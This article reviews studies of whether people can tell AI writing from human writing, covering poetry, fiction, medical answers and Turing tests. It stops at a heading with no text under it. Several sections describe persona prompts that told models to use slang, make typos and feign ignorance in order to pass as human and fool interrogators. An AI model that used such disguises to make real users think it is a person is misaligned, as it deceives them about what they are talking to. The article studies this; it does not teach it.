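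In a Czech experiment reported in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025) cut 16 published poems at a natural break and had GPT-4.5 write the next stanza, using its first attempt. The 126 readers, mostly students and acquaintances of the researchers, each saw either the poet's stanza or the AI's, and correctly guessed whether a person or AI wrote it 45.8% of the time. They also liked the AI's stanzas more, rating them 2.0 on a five-step scale, compared with 1.4 for the poets' stanzas.

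The poems came from two genres, recent verse from a poetry magazine and classic nonsense verse. The table gives readers' average ratings and the share of authors they identified correctly.

| | Modern: human | Modern: AI | Nonsense: human | Nonsense: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhymes | 0.31 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.54 |
| Makes sense | 1.61 | 2.49 | 1.71 | 1.80 |
| Seems serious | 1.63 | 2.50 | 1.01 | 1.19 |
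| Authors identified correctly | 40.2% (both kinds) | | 51.4% (both kinds) | |

In the nonsense verse, the human and AI stanzas rhymed equally and made about equally little sense, and readers guessed which was which at chance level. Readers guessed wrong 60% of the time in the modern verse, where GPT-4.5's stanzas rhymed more and were easier to understand. One of the originals is a free-verse poem about two old acquaintances meeting in a jellyfish museum. GPT-4.5 continued it in rhyme, with time standing still as the two look into each other's eyes.

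This result is what Porter and Machery's account predicts, in another language and with a newer model. But it rests on only 16 pairs of stanzas, and the genres differ in more than rhyme and clarity. Marklová and colleagues also point out that readers may have liked a stanza less because they thought an AI wrote it, or the other way around.

### Picking the best of the AI's poems

Before 2023, AI poems usually needed a person's help to pass as human. In a competition at Dartmouth College between 2016 and 2018, judges easily identified sonnets written by hand-built programs. Köbis and Mossink later gave GPT-2 the opening lines of human poems and paired its continuations with the originals. Readers could detect the AI poems when the continuations were picked at random, but not when people had first picked the best ones. Readers still slightly preferred the human poems, whether or not they knew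 which were by AI.

Choosing the best of a model's poems can raise its ratings because the poems vary in quality. If readers' ratings of the poems follow a bell curve and the chooser has exactly the readers' taste, the best of ten can be expected to score about 1.5 standard deviations above the model's average. If the chooser's taste has only a 0.5 correlation with the readers', the gain is half as large, but that may still be enough to lift the chosen poems from below the human average to above it. Researchers who select AI poems are therefore testing both the model and the chooser.

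Human poems go through selection too. Poets discard drafts, editors reject submissions, and later readers forget most published poems. Porter and Machery compared ChatGPT's first attempts with poems that had survived this selection, which makes the AI's higher ratings more surprising.

Haiku are a useful comparison because the form fixes the length, though they are so short that a judge has little evidence to go on. Jimpei Hitsuwari and colleagues at Kyoto University had 385 people rate haiku by professional poets and by an AI. The AI haiku that people had selected received the highest ratings for beauty, while unselected ones scored the same as the poets'. Readers could not tell human from AI haiku, but Kyoto University's *Basho in the machine* (2022) reports that they gave lower scores to those they believed were by AI. A Japanese-language release from Kyoto University (2022) adds that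 the people who selected the AI haiku and most of the raters were amateurs, and that experienced haiku poets might judge quite differently.

People can also shape the poems before selecting them. For *Creating a digital poet* (Tohar, Hayat and Leshem, 2026), two of the researchers coached GPT-4 in Hebrew verse for seven months, as a teacher would in a poetry workshop. They set a principle, criticised its drafts and had it summarise the lesson for later sessions. GPT-4 learned to write coherent free verse but never managed consistent rhyme and metre, whereas ChatGPT tends to write rhymed, metrical verse in English. The researchers then had it write 30 poems, kept 20 to avoid near-duplicates, and lost two to recording problems.

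Fifty humanities students and graduates each read three of these poems and three by established poets, matched for length. They judged 54% of the human poems and 52% of the AI poems to be written by humans. Their average accuracy was 51%, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 57%, so they may have had a modest ability to tell the poems apart. Tohar and colleagues note that the poems may still differ in literary value. The AI had also received seven months of expert teaching, whereas Porter and Machery used a one-line prompt.

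### Trained readers and newer models

Training in literature did not help Tohar and colleagues' readers much, and the Czech experiment found no benefit from experience with poetry, though only nine of its 126 readers had an advanced or professional background. In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry*, Biswas, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) used 16 judges with some knowledge of poetry. Three openly available models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, imitated 11 contemporary authors, given two poems by each. The researchers told the models not to use em dashes, a well-known sign of AI text, and removed any that remained.

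These judges were right about 45% of the time. If each judge read all twenty poems, guessing would usually produce a score between 44% and 56%, so they may have been guessing. Some of the human poems came from social media, and some used spellings such as "love u", so judges can score poorly even when the human poems aren't by famous or difficult poets.

The clearest exception is *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), which tested a newer model, GPT-5.2. Five native speakers who were studying Korean literature read 40 sets of three poems: one by a person, one GPT-5.2 wrote unaided and one it wrote with guidance on form. They ranked the poems in each set by how naturally they read as human work, with two points for first place and one for second. The human poems averaged 48.8 points out of 80, the guided AI poems 45.0 and the unaided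 ones 26.2.

Readers with literary training rated GPT-5.2's ordinary poems well below human ones, whereas ordinary American readers had rated GPT-3.5's poems above human ones. The two studies also differed in language, poems and the question asked, so training may not fully explain the reversal. Guidance on form closed most of the gap between GPT-5.2's poems and the human ones. The remaining 3.8 points were not statistically significant, but a real difference of that size could easily go undetected with only five evaluators who agreed moderately.

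## How much depends on the topic and the human text chosen?

Davis suspected that readers would have rated the human poems higher if Porter and Machery had picked more popular poets. The same doubt applies to every blind comparison, because an AI's win rate depends on the human writing chosen as well as on the AI.

GPT-3.5's medical advice won 78.6% of evaluations against volunteers' replies on a Reddit forum. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, instead compared GPT-3.5 with a published handbook that answers 263 common questions from Chinese patients with inflammatory bowel disease. Eight senior specialists wrote most of the handbook, with help from 55 other practitioners and five experienced patients, and it had reached its ninth printing. In September 2023 the researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5. Three doctors and three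 patients then chose between the two answers to each question without knowing the source. They preferred GPT-3.5's answer in 48.4% of 1,578 choices, with a confidence interval of 45.9% to 50.9%.

The better human text is the obvious explanation for the 30-point drop, but the studies also differed in other ways:

- The handbook covers typical questions in Chinese, while the forum posts were individual cases in English.
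- Half of the handbook's judges were patients, whereas all the forum study's judges were health professionals.
- The researchers helped GPT-3.5 when it misread a question. Chinese bowel patients say "hormone" when they mean glucocorticoids, for example, and the chatbot received up to three prompts to clear up such terms.
- The research team had compiled the handbook, and the three doctors who judged it were co-authors of the study. They may have recognised its answers.

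Two of the six judges also admitted noticing two distinct styles. Yan and colleagues expected that GPT-3.5 would have done much better against doctors in online communities.

One result in the study also suggests that the choice of human text matters. Patients had helped write the handbook's answers to 20 of the questions, and on those the judges rated the human answers significantly higher than GPT-3.5's. The AI and the judges were the same as for the other questions, but the patients' contributions mainly concerned emotional matters, so the topic differed as well as who wrote the answers.

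### Five pairs and 86,000 readers

Yan and colleagues used many texts and few judges. The New York Times did the opposite in March 2026, when Kevin Roose and Stuart Thompson published a quiz with five pairs of short passages. They had asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to pick strong existing writing and then write its own version in its own voice. Readers were to choose the passage they liked best, regardless of how it was produced, according to the instructions reproduced in Briefly's *Who's a Better Writer*. SmarterX's *54% of Readers Preferred the Machine* reports that more than 86,000 people took part and 54% preferred the AI's passages.

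*[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, an essay by a reader who preferred the human passage every time, gives the split in readers' preferences for each pair at the time of writing.

| Human passage | Subject of the AI's version | Readers choosing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian*, on the permanence of war | A boy, his grandfather and a ruined church | 50% |
| Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea*, on the dangers of magic | The hidden costs of magical healing | 49% |
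| Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World*, on science and spirituality | Matter from dying stars in our bones | 65% |
| Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall*, on concealing one's past | Letters with several meanings | 44% |
| Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish", on a fish that doesn't fight | The burial of a dead owl | 48% |

Readers chose the AI 51% of the time on average, so the 54% seems to be the share of readers who preferred it, meaning those who chose it in at least three of the five pairs. If each reader's five choices were independent, the shares in the table would put about 52% of readers in that group, close to the published figure.

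Either number seems very precise with so many readers, but only if the question is about these ten passages. To learn about AI and human prose in general, we have to treat the five pairs as a sample of all the pairs that the Times could have used. The standard error of the average win rate is then roughly

√(s²/T + r²/N)

where s is the spread of the true win rates between pairs, T is the number of pairs, r is the spread of a single choice (50 percentage points when readers split evenly) and N is the total number of choices. The five shares have a standard deviation of about 8 points. With 430,000 choices, the second term is almost zero, but the first is 64/5, so the standard error is 3.6 points. Allowing for the small number of pairs, the 95% range runs from about 41% to 61%. Ten times as many readers would leave it unchanged. The Sagan pair alone decides which side is ahead, since the AI's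 average over the other four is 48%.

The passages were also very short, at 50 to 74 words, and the AI's was longer in every pair, by about ten words on average. FlowingData, a site about statistics, expected longer passages to favour human writers, and Mauk made the same objection to the imitation study. The format also hurt the human side because each human passage came from a longer work, while the AI wrote its version to stand alone. One commenter on *[Hot take] Problems with AI prose* preferred the AI's passage about stars to Sagan's partly because Sagan seemed to assert something without arguing for it, though the surrounding pages presumably did.

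Well-known passages have the opposite effect. Leddy (2026), in *AI or Humans?*, pointed out that any reader of modern American poetry would probably recognise one of the samples at once, so the comparison would not be blind for that reader. If one reader in ten recognised "The Fish" and always chose it, the AI's 48% overall would mean that the other readers chose the AI 53% of the time.

Leddy also objected that Claude had picked the human samples, and thought some of them not especially good. Claude could have chosen passages that it can match, or ones that represent their authors poorly, but nobody can tell from the results whether it did. Its choices could also have helped the human side, since it picked celebrated writers. Drawing at random from a list of acclaimed books would have avoided leaving the choice to Claude.

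### When a preference test becomes a guessing game

The quiz's title revealed that one passage in each pair came from an AI, and some readers tried to identify it. In *Can Human Writers Compete with Humans Using A.I. To Churn Out Material?*, a Cobb County Courier columnist reported getting "60 percent right", although the question was about taste. In *AI and beauty*, Wageman, an English teacher, explains that she preferred the passage about a ruined church to McCarthy's, which she found thorny and hard to follow. She chose McCarthy's anyway because she decided that a person had almost certainly written it.

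The journalist Max Read argues in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* that readers in preference tests often decide first which passage sounds human, then prefer it because they want to prefer human writing. Porter and Machery proposed the reverse, that readers first like a poem and then credit it to a person. Either order would produce a link between liking a text and thinking it human. But if Read is right, the AI's win rate would shift with readers' beliefs about what AI prose sounds like, even if the texts stayed the same.

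The AI lost Wageman's vote because she guessed correctly which passage it wrote. A reader who thought a human wrote the plain passage would have voted for it on the same basis. The size of either effect is unknown. An experimenter could estimate them by comparing the choices of readers who know that some of the text came from an AI with those of readers who aren't told.

### Three stories on each side

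In the Times quiz, a reader who cares more about owls than fish could choose the AI's passage because of its subject. *Bot or not* (2026), by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, reduced that problem by using three stories by human authors and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. 新京报 (2026), a Beijing newspaper, describes ChatGPT's stories as versions generated from the human ones. The study's 1,682 adults each read one story and were told, sometimes falsely, that a person or an AI had written it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*.

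According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026), ChatGPT's stories scored 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement than the human stories, and readers rated them a further 3% higher when they thought a person had written them. Weisberg suggests that AI prose is clearer and easier to process, and says the AI versions usually stated their themes outright, while the human stories left readers to infer them. This difference remained even though the themes were matched, and it resembles the one between ChatGPT's poems and Eliot's.

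An AI that generates its story from a human one also starts with part of the work done, as in the experiment on literary imitation. And three stories are a small sample of human fiction. If the stories in each pair were equally good and ChatGPT had an even chance of winning each comparison, it would win all three one time in eight, however many people read them.

Another 905 people took part in two identification tests. Each read a human and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and said which was which. They were right 39% of the time in one test and 52% in the other. Chance differences between the two groups of readers would rarely produce a 13-point gap, so something else about the tests probably differed. A typical headline, The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), fits the 52% result better than the 39% result, which is too far below chance to be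 guessing.

Appel, Malecki and colleagues used far more stories than Sears and Weisberg. They collected 100 stories from students and 100 from ChatGPT, written to similar prompts, and randomly assigned one to each of 380 readers. Readers found the two kinds equally novel and entertaining but were less absorbed in ChatGPT's, whereas Sears and Weisberg's readers had been more absorbed in them. The researchers attributed the lower absorption to ChatGPT's sparing use of personal pronouns. The version of ChatGPT and the measures may explain some of the disagreement, but the students were presumably not better writers than Sears and Weisberg's authors. The disagreement more likely shows that a result from three stories can easily fail to hold for a hundred.

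In an extreme case, Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, had 20 people read two stories by GPT-4o and one by the novelist Alberto Moravia. A single story represents all human writing, and a reader who picked a favourite at random would choose an AI story two times out of three rather than half the time.

### How a topic helps one side or gives it away

Some topics suit what models do well, and the Sagan pair may be an example. The AI's passage repeats the popular and pleasing idea that our bodies contain matter from old stars, while Sagan's makes a claim about spirituality that readers can reject. One commenter on the quiz chose the AI's version because he disagreed with Sagan, and the quiz counted his choice as a vote for AI writing.

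A topic can also reveal who wrote a text, which researchers call leakage. A review of a restaurant that opened last week, a memory of a particular street or a reference to an event after the model's training all point to a person, whatever the prose is like. Suppose 30% of the human texts in a set contain such a detail, and judges always identify the human text when they see one but otherwise guess. In side-by-side pairs, they will be right in 65% of cases (30% plus half of the remaining 70%). The experimenter may then report that people can recognise AI writing, even though the judges were only responding to the subject matter.

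*Columbia Journalism Review* kept the subject constant in a quiz about ledes, the opening sentences of news stories. For each of five published ledes, its staff told ChatGPT the news event and the outlet. For example, they requested one sentence in NPR's style about 49 Afrikaners moving to the US as refugees. Nearly 1,500 responses averaged 59.87% correct. Differences in content may still give away some answers, because a reporter knows details of the event that a one-line prompt leaves out.

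It is hard to say how much detection varies by subject, because studies in different fields also use different models, lengths and judges. In Google DeepMind's *A moral Turing test* (2026), people read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and identified the source more often than chance, but less than 75% of the time. The topic may not be the reason this result differs from the 60% for news ledes and the 39% and 52% for short stories. The Czech poetry experiment is better evidence because the same readers judged modern and nonsense verse, and the same model wrote the AI poems in both genres. Readers did worse on the modern poems, though the two genres differed in more than subject.

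### The Loebner contests

Topics mattered in conversation tests well before language models. Hugh Loebner, an American businessman, offered a prize for the most human-seeming computer program, and the first contest took place in Boston in November 1991. No program of the time could cope with an open conversation, so the organisers gave each program and each hidden person one topic and asked the judges to keep to it. They recruited ten judges without expertise in computing through a newspaper advertisement.

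Joseph Weintraub's program PC Therapist, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", won, and five of the ten judges took it for a person. Three judges mistook Cynthia Clay, a woman answering questions about Shakespeare, for a program, at least one of them because she knew more about Shakespeare than the judge thought any person could.

Both mistakes depended on the topic. In whimsical conversation, a reply that ignores the question can pass for wit, so the program's main weakness looked like a conversational style. Expert knowledge of Shakespeare matched what the judges expected of a computer. If the topics had been swapped, the program would probably have failed quickly and Clay might have convinced more judges.

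In 1994 Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, made the classic criticism of limiting the topic. He argued that Turing's test is demanding because the interrogator may bring up anything, and a program can't prepare for every subject. Limiting the topic removes most of that difficulty, as does asking judges to avoid trick questions, which the organisers did. Shieber also noted that the topic of whimsical conversation hardly restricts what can be discussed. He thought such a contest would reward tricks and teach little about building machines that understand language. The organisers could answer that an unrestricted test in 1991 would have ended in seconds and taught nothing either. They dropped the topic limits in 1995.

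The choice of judges added to the effect. People who understood such programs would have known that one from that period was more likely to dodge a question than to discuss *Hamlet* in detail.

### How to match the topics

The simplest method is to give both sides the same brief. In August 2025 the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence had four authors, including himself and Robin Hobb, and an AI write flash fiction of about 350 words on "a demon" (*So ... is AI writing any good?*, 2025). The four authors had sold around 15 million books between them. Readers cast 964 votes, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. An AI story came top, and the AI's stories averaged higher ratings than the authors'.

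A shared brief prevents readers from choosing by subject, but it can also give away a story's surprise. In Thing of Things' *AIs can beat human fiction writers*, one human story built up to the revelation that a girl had summoned a demon, but the reviewer knew the prompt, had already read seven stories about demons, and spent the whole story waiting for one to appear. Showing each reader a single pair, without stating the brief, would have avoided this. The human authors were also novelists working at an unfamiliar length. Lawrence believes the humans would have won completely with 20,000-word novellas, though he couldn't persuade busy authors to write them or enough people to read them.

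Commissioning new human text prevents recognition, because no reader can have seen it before and no model can have trained on it. For a 2024 study at the University of California, Berkeley, described by Pohl, Nina Beguš gave people and AI tools the same short prompts, based on the myth of Pygmalion, in which a sculptor falls in love with his statue. She collected 250 human responses and 80 AI stories. But commissioned text comes only from people who accept the fee. A comparison with paid volunteers or students is weak evidence about professional authors, so researchers should report who wrote the texts, how long they had and what they earned.

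In *How Creative is AI writing?*, Asano and Bastos kept the topic equal by comparing the original second halves of 25 Japanese stories with endings that AI wrote for the same first halves. Fifty-eight people with backgrounds in creative writing ranked the endings. The original author still had an advantage because they had written the opening with an ending in mind, and a reader might already know the published story.

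None of these methods removes the need for many topics. Researchers should draw topics at random from a list that they fix before anyone writes, and keep every topic they draw, including those where the AI does badly. If win rates vary between topics as much as they did in the Times quiz, 30 pairs with 100 readers each (3,000 choices) would give a 95% range of about 3.5 points either side of the average. The quiz collected about 430,000 choices, but its range was 10 points either side because it used only five pairs. The estimate for 30 pairs is rough, since it relies on the variation among those five, but fewer pairs would give the same precision only if win rates varied less between topics.

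The list of questions also limits what the result can show. Yan and colleagues' 263 questions support a conclusion about bowel disease patients' common questions, but a conclusion about medical advice in general would need questions from all of medicine.

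## What makes an AI pass for human in conversation?

In a conversation, the judge can choose the topic and follow up on weak answers. The AI can adapt too, including its writing style. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, measured how much that style matters by running the same models with and without instructions to imitate a particular kind of person. Their preprint came out in March 2025 and the journal version in May 2026.

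In each game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with two "witnesses" on a split screen, one a person and one an AI, and then said which was the person. The players were 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness, so interrogators compared the AI with people from their own group. Games lasted up to five minutes. The median game had eight messages, each limited to 300 characters, so an interrogator usually saw only a few short replies from each witness. The researchers delayed the AI's replies based on message length, because an instant answer would have revealed which witness was the AI.

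OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B played under two prompts. The plain prompt stated that the model was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and included recent news and the instructions given to the human players. The persona prompt added a character, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. GPT-4o played only with the plain prompt. As a sensitivity control, the researchers included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that builds replies by matching patterns and swapping keywords. The table gives the share of the 1,023 games in which interrogators picked the AI as the human.

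| AI witness | Students | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona prompt led most interrogators to mistake GPT-4.5 for the human and the human for the AI. Their d′ fell from about 0.5 with the plain prompt, when they usually labeled the two correctly, to about −0.9 with the persona.

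### What the persona prompt adds

A persona prompt mostly adds surface cues, whereas length matching and normalisation remove them. The version Jones and Bergen used with GPT-4 in 2024 told the model to be very concise, use slang, make occasional spelling errors, not take the game too seriously and not know too much, especially about maths and languages. Some of these instructions also hide cues, because a model that writes short, slangy messages can't write its usual polished paragraphs. The experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from adopting human habits and how much from dropping a chatbot's habits.

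GPT-4o's result suggests that its chatbot habits greatly reduced its chances of passing for human. It could discuss almost any subject, yet with the plain prompt it did no better than ELIZA, a program written in the 1960s. Some interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because it did not behave as they expected an AI to, and one wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

The model matters as well as the prompt. With the same persona prompt, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games and LLaMa won 56%, so models differ in how well they can stay in character. Both figures also come from a favourable selection, because Jones and Bergen used the combinations that did best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models.

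Jones and Bergen accept that superficial faults can make a model fail, but argue that tricks alone cannot make it succeed, because in this format it has to seem more human than half of the real people it is compared with. The argument is weak if judges go by style. A side-by-side comparison rewards whichever witness shows more of the cue the judge is looking for, and a prompt can make a model show more of it than most people do. GPT-4.5 was told to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, while the human witnesses had no character to play. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 with the same instructions.

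### What interrogators asked and what they noticed

Interrogators cited linguistic style, such as a typo, more than anything else when they explained their verdicts. Style made up 27% of their reasons, down from 35% and 43% in the two earlier tests. Another 23% concerned how the conversation flowed, and some interrogators reported only a gut feeling.

Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50%. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators were most often right when they said something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions, though few did either. They were least often right when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Jones and Bergen point out that a model's training data contains many descriptions of what it feels like to be in love. The most accurate reasons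 interrogators gave for their verdicts concerned how a witness handled questions (one AI kept answering with questions) and what a witness didn't know. A witness who didn't know something that any AI would know was usually a person.

These are correlations, and skilled interrogators may have chosen different questions from less skilled ones. Advice like this also goes out of date quickly. In the 2024 test, interrogators who asked about human experiences were right 75% of the time, which was one of the better results.

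The cues in a persona prompt can also backfire. In the 2024 test, people who took a witness for human often cited an informal tone or spelling mistakes, but those who took a witness for an AI often said that it seemed too informal or seemed to be forcing a persona. Slow replies also led to opposite judgments. One interrogator was certain that GPT-4 was human because it had taken a while, supposedly to look up Addis Ababa. Another was certain that a real person was an AI, partly because the replies came slowly.

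### Students, online workers and a longer game

Students were more accurate than online workers against all six AI witnesses. The gap was largest for LLaMa, which, using the persona, won 65% of its games against online workers and 45% against students. Jones and Bergen suggest that students share slang and local knowledge, such as where to get lunch on campus, and can check whether a witness has it. The type of question doesn't seem to explain the gap. Students asked more about logic and maths, while online workers asked more about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo, but students did better with all but one kind of question. The persona fooled students less often even though it was much closer in age to them (average 21) than to the online workers (average 39). Still, the students picked GPT-4.5 over their classmates 69% of the time.

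Five minutes is short, so the researchers repeated the test with 205 new online workers who had to talk for a full 15 minutes. The median conversation now had 22 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, and used the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its 150 games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

Jones and Bergen take this as evidence that the five-minute result was not an artefact of time pressure. That is fair, but the extra time may still have helped the interrogators. Among online workers, LLaMa's win rate fell by about 10 points from 65% in the short games, and ELIZA's fell by about the same amount from 27%. Either drop could be due to chance. LLaMa's win rate was significantly above 50% in the short games, but not significantly different from 50% in the longer ones. GPT-5 never played the short version, so we can't tell whether the extra time or the change of model explains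 the drop from GPT-4.5's 76% to GPT-5's 59%.

### One witness or two

Jones and Bergen's earlier tests were simpler, with one witness and a verdict of "human" or "AI". The first, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, was a public online game in which the best GPT-4 prompt passed as human 49.7% of the time. The second, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), had 500 participants recruited through Prolific, and an adapted version of that prompt passed 54% of the time. ELIZA passed 22% of the time in both tests. The published version of the second paper, by Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025), added a test with students and GPT-4o.

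When judges see only one witness, a bias toward answering "human" or "AI" can raise or lower the AI's pass rate, so the rate means little unless it is compared with how often the same judges call real people human. The table shows the judges' sensitivity, calculated from these two rates, and the win rate the AI could expect if judges of that sensitivity saw it side by side with a person.

| One-witness test | AI judged human | People judged human | d′ | Expected AI win rate beside a person |
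|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public game, best GPT-4 prompt | 49.7% | 66% | 0.42 | 38% |
| Prolific, GPT-4 | 54% | 67% | 0.34 | 41% |
| Students, GPT-4o | 77% | 71% | −0.19 | 55% |

By this estimate, GPT-4 would have lost a side-by-side test in 2024, although the paper's title said that people could not distinguish it from a human. Jones and Bergen had decided in advance that GPT-4 would pass if its rate was not significantly below 50% and ELIZA's was. GPT-4 met that standard, but interrogators judged real people to be human significantly more often than they did GPT-4. The estimate assumes that judges question one witness as well as they question two, which may not be true. GPT-4o's 77% is also hard to compare with its 21% in the three-party test, because it had the persona in the first test and only the plain prompt in the second.

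The second witness lets interrogators compare the AI with an actual person rather than with their idea of one. They also know that exactly one witness is human. With a single witness, they have to guess how common machines are. In the Prolific test, about three-quarters of the interrogators were talking to a machine, but they answered "human" about half of the time. Mixed groups make the guess even harder. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 language models talked in groups where everyone was both judge and respondent, and some of the models still passed for human.

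Adding a second witness also makes the AI's result depend on the person it faces. A human witness who is bored, guarded or slow to type can lose to a mediocre imitation, and one who tries hard can beat a good imitation. Jones and Bergen suggest that future tests could offer players incentives.

Jones and Bergen cite two earlier three-party tests, run by other researchers with older models, in which interrogators caught the machine more than 90% of the time. The age of the models can't fully explain these rates, because interrogators in Jones and Bergen's own games caught ELIZA only 77% of the time, and ELIZA is cruder than any language model of the past few years. Interrogators in the older tests probably had a better chance to catch the machine, whether because they had more time, made more effort or faced a model whose prompt disguised it less.

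### Reading the conversation instead of holding it

People often read AI text in conversations they aren't part of, such as exchanges between strangers online. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) had 109 students each read 50 of 500 transcripts from the public game. The students identified the witness correctly 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the interrogators who had held the conversations. They judged the best GPT-4 witness human 78% of the time and real people 58%, a d′ of about −0.6, so they too misread the difference. They still identified ELIZA as a machine 85% of the time.

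Readers may have scored lower than interrogators because they could not ask follow-up questions or see how long a reply took. But the readers were students and the interrogators came from social media, which could also explain the difference in scores. Readers also did worse on longer transcripts. Interrogators could end a conversation early and may have done so when something gave the witness away, which would leave the clearest evidence in the short transcripts.

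Readers improved slightly as they went on, without feedback. Many said they first looked for formal language and good grammar as signs of AI, then switched to looking for misplaced slang and excessive informality. If that habit spreads, a persona prompt like Jones and Bergen's will lose some of its effect.

Rathi and colleagues also gave the transcripts to GPT-4, which was right only 36% of the time. Newer models do much better. Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, turned 557 games from the three-party test into pairs of transcripts and asked software which conversation had a human witness. The live interrogators had been right in 55% of these games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 76%. GPTZero, the AI-text classifier, scored 89% when it saw only the witnesses' messages.

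The persona prompt fooled the language models almost as effectively as it fooled people.

| Judge | AI with plain prompt | AI with persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Live interrogators | 69% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 59% |

GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed between the two conditions. Slang and feigned ignorance therefore hid the model from judges who attend to what a witness says and how it behaves, but not from software that looks for statistical patterns in the wording. Counting words did not reveal those patterns, since a simple classifier based on word frequency scored 47%, no better than guessing. GPTZero was right only 59% of the time when the AI was ELIZA, which both language models recognised every time. The newer judges may have had an advantage, because their training could have included text by the older models they were judging. Still, the conversations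 contained enough evidence to identify the AI in most games, and the interrogators either missed it or misread it.

### A Turing test without surface cues

Turing's game uses typed answers to keep voice out of the comparison, and a test with speech gives a rough idea of how much voice helps judges. Judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026) correctly classified 84% of spoken conversations between a person and a machine and 70% of those between two people. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.5, compared with 0.34 for GPT-4 in text. The two tests also used different systems and judges, so voice may not account for the whole gap.

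Typed conversation still contains cues from style, length and timing. To remove them, an experimenter would have to send every message from both witnesses through the same rewriter and show the interrogator the two replies together at a fixed interval. The test would also need a weak chatbot such as ELIZA as a check, since rewriting could remove so much evidence that interrogators would fail to identify even an obvious machine. If GPT-4.5's win rates in Jones and Bergen's games depended mainly on style, both should move towards 50%, from 73% with the persona and 36% without it. A win rate that stayed high would mean that GPT-4.5 also chose more convincing things to say.

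No published test appears to have rewritten both the human's and the AI's messages. The closest is Segersven and Henttonen's Finnish test from May 2026, in *Cultural Competence in Context*, which matched the answers' length and timing. Each of 36 participants put written questions to another participant and to GPT-5.2, saw both answers at once, and chose the human. The researchers told GPT-5.2 to make each answer about as long as the human's. They also asked it to write its own persona prompt, so that the result would depend less on their own prompting skill. It proposed a Finnish student or worker aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, hesitates, forgets details, and avoids lists and constant friendly agreement.

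The researchers had expected GPT-5.2 to fail, because models are trained on far less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs considerably from written Finnish. In their final verdicts, 17 participants were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few participants, the test would usually have failed to detect a true accuracy of 60%. It also didn't include a weak chatbot to check that it could detect a less convincing machine.

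The judgments after each question are more informative, because Segersven and Henttonen sorted them by the evidence participants used. Judgments based on language were wrong significantly more often than right. Those based on signs of a personal life, such as memories and tastes, were right more often than wrong. So were those based on what participants knew about AI's limits, though that difference could be chance. In 23 cases a participant cited colloquial Finnish as proof of a human writer, and only 2 of those judgments were correct. One participant asked what advice each respondent would give their 10-year-old self. GPT-5.2 said not to worry so much about what others think, while the person recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The participant picked GPT-5.2 as the human because it used a colloquial verb form and left out a comma.

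Equal length and timing therefore did not remove the cue that misled participants most, and the model's prompt had strengthened it. Segersven and Henttonen say they don't know how much the length instruction helped GPT-5.2, and propose running the test with and without that instruction. People may also keep relying on length after it stops being a useful clue. In the written-answer experiments by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5's answers were no longer than people's, but human judges still treated a long answer as a sign of AI.

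Rewriting causes a problem in conversation that it doesn't cause in a research proposal. An interrogator may type nonsense to see how a witness reacts, and tidying both witnesses' reactions would remove the evidence the interrogator wanted. Giving both witnesses the same character to play would be simpler.

In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), the interrogators knew the person being imitated, who was one of the researchers. The imitator was either a friend of his or a language-model system that drew on ten years of his messages. Both had to sound like one particular man, so neither could win just by sounding casual. Interrogators chose the system over the friends in 7 of 10 rounds. In 20 rounds against the man himself, they chose him 13 times. Neither result differs significantly from chance, and only a much larger study could show whether the system is the better impostor.

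### Turing's criterion

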